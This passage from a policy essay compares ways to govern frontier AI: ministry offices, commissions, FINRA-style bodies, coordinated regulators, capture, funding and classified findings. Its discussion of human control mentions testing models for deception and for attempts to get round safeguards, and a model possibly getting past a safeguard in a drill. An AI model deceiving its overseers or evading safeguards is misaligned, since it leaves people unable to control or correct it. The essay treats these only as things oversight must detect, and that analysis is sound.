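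| Coordination of existing regulators | Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Each regulator keeps its own leaders | Each regulator, from its own budget |

### An office in a ministry

Ministers can set up an office in months, without a new law, and can change its direction just as quickly. The British and American AI offices both began as "AI Safety Institutes", and in 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the name. The directors of such an office can still be frank, as those of the British office were when they warned the prime minister that AI might outpace human oversight. Voters also know which minister to blame if the office fails.

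A ministry that promotes an industry is poorly placed to regulate its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The FRONTIER Act risks recreating that conflict because it relies on the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Most of the duties would go to an under secretary. The commerce secretary could fill that post without a Senate vote, which the department's other under secretaries need. Anthropic's draft bill also relies on the department and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the department chose not to go to court, no other agency could suspend the model.

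### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A commission usually has several members, often from more than one party, whose fixed terms end in different years. Under a 1935 Supreme Court ruling, Congress could also protect American commissioners by barring the president from dismissing them without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving such a reason. She sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the president. Thomas (2026) concludes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another.

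The NRC began to lose its independence before that ruling. In February 2025 an executive order required independent agencies to send their major rules to the White House for review. Another order, in May, required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, without giving a legal cause. By September a second commissioner, Bradley Crowell, was telling senators he could lose his job any day. The NRC gets nearly all its money from fees rather than general taxes, but this did not protect its commissioners. Since the Slaughter ruling, a commissioner in Hanson's position has had little hope of winning the job back in court.

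Some of the pressure on the NRC was legitimate. The agency had a reputation for slowness, and Congress had passed a law in 2024 to speed it up. Elected politicians are entitled to set a regulator's deadlines and priorities. But if a commissioner can be fired for voting against a particular reactor, the public can't tell whether an approval reflects the evidence or fear of dismissal.

The American ruling doesn't bind other countries, but their ministers can also put pressure on regulators. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted more emphasis on economic growth, eased out the chair of the competition regulator. The government appointed Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, as interim chair.

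A commission still has advantages even if politicians can dismiss its members. It has to vote, and the law can require each member to publish reasons for their vote. The law can also require the commission to publish every developer's drill results on fixed dates. A president could then replace the chair, but the new chair could not legally hide a failed drill.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers have to join it to trade securities, and it has more than 3,000 member firms (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection and record-keeping, examines firms, and can fine them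 or bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite the rules itself, though it rarely does. In November 2026 it also proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a huge database of share and options trading that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC thought the system was hard to administer because it had 29 owners.

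FINRA reserves 12 seats on its board for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) sets aside three of the industry seats for small firms, so that large firms can't fill all ten. The public majority is narrow, because if the ten industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win, even if the chief executive votes against them.

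The public majority dates from a scandal. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq share market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, when an eighth was possible. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, instead of $125. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police it. In 1996 the SEC found that the dealers had gained undue influence over the predecessor and required it to have more public representation.

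On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse this and let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the original conflict of interest disappeared when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that an industry majority would bring more expertise. The first point is fair, but brokers still have an interest in lenient rules. A country that models its AI body on FINRA should put the public majority in the statute, so that a later supervisor cannot waive it.

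### Proposals for an AI version

The best-known plan to copy FINRA comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, proposes a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests about every quarter and eventually write secret ones of its own.

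Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hassabis would test models for deception and for attempts to get round safeguards, both of which bear on human control. But his essay includes no check on whether a company's staff would notice such behaviour and stop it, and a review 30 days before release would miss most of a model's internal use.

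Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported in July that the White House was reviewing the plan, although nobody had settled how to fund the regulator or what tests it would use. Officials then drafted an executive order to create the regulator, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

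Other technology companies opposed the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump so in a phone call in August. According to The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, one person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to drop the idea, only to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also objected, though Musk had praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that the three men worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, and the voluntary White House Accord followed at the end of September.

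Their worry about concentrated power was reasonable. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported that Bessent himself warned Congress in September against letting the large labs capture their regulator. But the episode shows how easily a few executives can reach a president. A regulator that existed only by executive order would be vulnerable to similar phone calls whenever it did something unwelcome, so it needs a statute.

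### Thomas's design

Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, published a much more detailed version in July. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. In April, Thomas had wanted a seat for each company, but in the July version members would elect their representatives. This would make it harder for one company to push through rules that hurt its rivals.

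The organisation's staff would test models, including those in internal use, and audit how companies train and monitor them. A federal supervisor built from CAISI would approve the organisation's rules. It could ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the organisation failed to produce an adequate one. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who could raise concerns directly with the board. These officers might need a licence to sign off tests, and they would keep it if they moved to another company, even after halting a training run over their employer's objections.

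Thomas argues that the governors would be safer from political pressure than the heads of any agency, because only the board could remove them. American audit regulation gives some reason for doubt. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as a private non-profit, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down its members' protection from dismissal. The SEC removed its chair in 2021, and another chair resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new leader. The SEC chooses the audit board's members but not FINRA's governors, so Thomas's design might fare better. But the supervisor in his design could veto new governors and would control the budget, which would give a determined president a lot of influence.

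Thomas also expects members to support enforcement because each will want its rivals examined. This will sometimes be true, but on Nasdaq many competing dealers followed the same profitable practice for years. If all five frontier developers found surprise stop drills expensive, they would share an interest in making the drills easier.

### The constitutional objection

Under American law, Congress can't give private people the power to coerce others unless a government body keeps the final say. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, Cato Institute, 2026) argues that this rule would undermine an AI version of FINRA. A private board could shut a company out of the market with too little public accountability if the government supervised it loosely. Closer supervision would involve approvals and appeals, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

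Securities regulation has moved steadily towards closer supervision. In the 1930s the head of the SEC compared its reserve powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress enlarged those powers in 1975, after self-regulation proved inadequate. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the case.

That decision matters for human control because an order to stop a model within minutes is both the most urgent order and among the most coercive. If a private organisation gave the order, the developer could argue that it had lost its main product before any public official had considered the case. The organisation could still run the drills and report a failure at once, but a public official should give the order.

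Frazier would have Congress charter several specialist evaluators, each under an existing agency. One for biological risks might answer to the health department, and one for hacking to the cybersecurity agency. This would make good use of the agencies' expertise, but none of them specialises in loss of control, which Frazier counts among the real risks of frontier AI. CAISI would set the common minimum standard for evaluation, so Congress would have to explicitly assign loss of control to it.

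### Coordinating existing regulators

British regulators also prefer to build on existing regulators. In February 2026 the equality, data protection and communications regulators told a parliamentary committee that they wanted a coordinating body instead of a single AI regulator. They argued that AI has so many uses that each field's own regulator can judge it best. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. Four of them have worked together since 2020 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which runs joint teams on subjects such as algorithms and encryption.

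They are probably right about organisations that use AI. A bank supervisor knows which payments a bank can't reverse, and a hospital inspector knows how tired the night staff are. A central body would take years to learn as much about every industry. A company or politician would also find it hard to capture 13 regulators at once.

The case is much weaker for developers. None of the three regulators can refuse approval to a new AI product, and their powers cover how people use AI, not how a developer trains a model or runs it internally. The breach of Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, which no bank or hospital supervisor would have been monitoring. Regulators also have an interest in opposing a new body that would compete with them for money and powers. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which nobody would leave without a dedicated regulator.

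Coordination also fails if the regulators can't afford it. The equality regulator's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35% cut. Asking it to examine AI agents as well would achieve little without more money.

### Capture

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It can happen in a government office as well as in a self-regulatory organization (SRO). In 2008, investigators found that staff of the US Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from oil companies and policed offshore safety, had accepted gifts from the industry. Two years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and the government broke up the agency to separate revenue collection from safety regulation.

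Nguyen and colleagues identify five questions that the FINRA-style plans leave open. They concern independence, access and talent, legitimacy, national security, and the unsettled science of testing.

They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough to keep the body independent, because the interests of its public members can shift over time. They would keep AI companies' money away from any work that defines "safe" or "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. This is a good division, but money from neutral sources may be scarce, since many of the large donors in this field made their fortunes in technology.

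Industry money is less dangerous when no single company pays much of it. An average FINRA member supplies about 0.03% of the fees. If five AI developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would supply 20%, and one late payment could force the body to stop hiring. Thomas instead proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits in the statute. A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of computing power, and they build advanced models or own stakes in companies that do. The tax authority should therefore collect the levy at a rate fixed by law, and the body should hold about a year's spending in reserve.

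Depending on fines can also distort a regulator's judgement. FINRA (2026) accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them. An AI body could avoid the problem by passing all fines to the treasury.

A company can also influence the body by withdrawing access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that link a company's payments with model access, including access to unreleased models, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either. A statutory right to inspect would be stronger, because the company couldn't renegotiate it.

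Staff who move between the body and the companies raise a harder problem. An examiner who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy it. Yet a 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later left for private law firms had mostly pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. AI has fewer employers than law, so the same may not be true of AI examiners. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a stable profession and to pay for students' training in return for a period of public service. These measures would help more than a long ban on joining the industry, which could put off the best applicants.

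An American body funded by American companies would face doubts about its legitimacy mainly abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept its standards, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. A smaller country that had to rely on such a body could at least ask to observe its drills, since the time taken to stop an AI system means the same thing in any country.

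### Combining the forms

A country can divide the work among several institutions. A public commission with its own statute should issue orders, impose fines and carry out surprise inspections. Existing regulators can test banks, hospitals and other users of AI in their own fields, using methods and trained examiners from the commission. A non-profit organisation with some industry money could develop testing software and train evaluators, but should have no power to punish anyone.

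A commission is less likely to resist the president in the United States than in other countries. The United States would still gain from having several commissioners who vote in public, because a single official in the Commerce Department could drop a case without anyone outside knowing. The main disadvantage is time. Thomas thinks a new agency would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up, so CAISI might have to start the work.

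### Budgets and pay

The AI testing bodies are tiny compared with the older regulators.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| US CAISI | $11 million to $15 million; $28 million planned for 2027 | A few dozen |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million in 2025 | About 2,800 in 2025 |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, safety staff only | About $1.8 billion | More than 7,000 |
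| FINRA | $1.3 billion | About 4,000 |

Total budgets can mislead, because these bodies oversee very different numbers of companies. The NRC's budget comes to at most about $10 million for each of the country's 94 working reactors, since the agency also has other duties. FINRA's comes to about $430,000 per firm. If an AI body had five frontier developers to watch, a budget of $100 million would give it $20 million for each. That is less generous than it sounds, given what the body would have to pay for.

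An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, each year's $100 million would pay about 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing, inspectors, lawyers or offices.

The engineers would also need AI. If each used as much as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, $2,400 worth a day, that would add $600,000 per engineer over 250 working days. The cost per engineer would rise to $1.6 million, so $100 million would pay for only 62.

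The body could instead pay high salaries only for work that needs them. Forty engineers with that much AI would cost $64 million. The remaining $36 million would pay for 180 inspectors, investigators and lawyers at $200,000 each. They would run stop drills and interview night staff. Large tests of unreleased models would still cost extra, unless developers had to supply the computing.

Under the discussion draft, CAISI could have charged fees to auditors and large developers and paid critical technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act authorises no specific sum for its new office, gives it no special hiring power and lets it charge only limited fees. A public body can be funded by industry fees if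 the law allows it. In Representative Jayapal's framework, for example, charter fees would fund the new authority, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Thomas concedes that Congress could let an ordinary agency pay market salaries, but says that in practice it doesn't allow civil servants to earn $1 million. This limit on pay is one of the best arguments for an SRO. But the British institute has recruited well-regarded researchers with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for senior technical posts, so some people will accept much less money to do public work with early access to frontier models. It is less certain that enough of them will stay, particularly if the body becomes known for having its findings ignored.

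### Secrets and classified findings

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Its examiners may discover how to get a model to break into a power company, whereas FINRA's examiners look at trading records. The body's own security therefore has to be at least as good as that of the companies it inspects, and this will take a large part of its budget.

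Too much secrecy would also do harm. If officials classified most results, the public couldn't judge the body's work and other developers might not learn of a shared fault. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national-security restrictions tend to grow when nobody has defined them, so they want three levels of disclosure from the first day:

- The public sees unclassified ratings.
- The developer also gets confidential findings about its own models.
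- Only people with security clearance see the details of dangerous capabilities.

A small, cleared group within the intelligence agencies could tell the testers about threats, but the agencies would not write the tests.

Most evidence about human control could go in the first level. The public can safely learn that a company's staff took three hours to stop a model, or missed four of ten planted faults. How the model got past a safeguard may have to stay secret until the developer has fixed the weakness. The body could publish the result of every drill by default and require a named official to give written reasons for withholding one. Those reasons should expire after, say, 90 days unless the official renews them.

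Someone outside the body must also be able to see what it withholds. A few legislators and an independent inspector, all with security clearance, could compare the classified findings with the public ratings and report whether the two match. Without that check, a government could protect a favoured developer by classifying the developer's failures.

Requiring security clearance also makes hiring harder. Clearance can take six months or more, and many AI researchers in the United States and Britain are foreign citizens, who usually can't get the highest levels. The body should therefore separate the work that needs clearance from the rest. Tests for hacking and biological weapons will often need it, but timing a stop drill or planting faults in a correspondence agent's logs usually won't. The body could start that work while other recruits wait for clearance.
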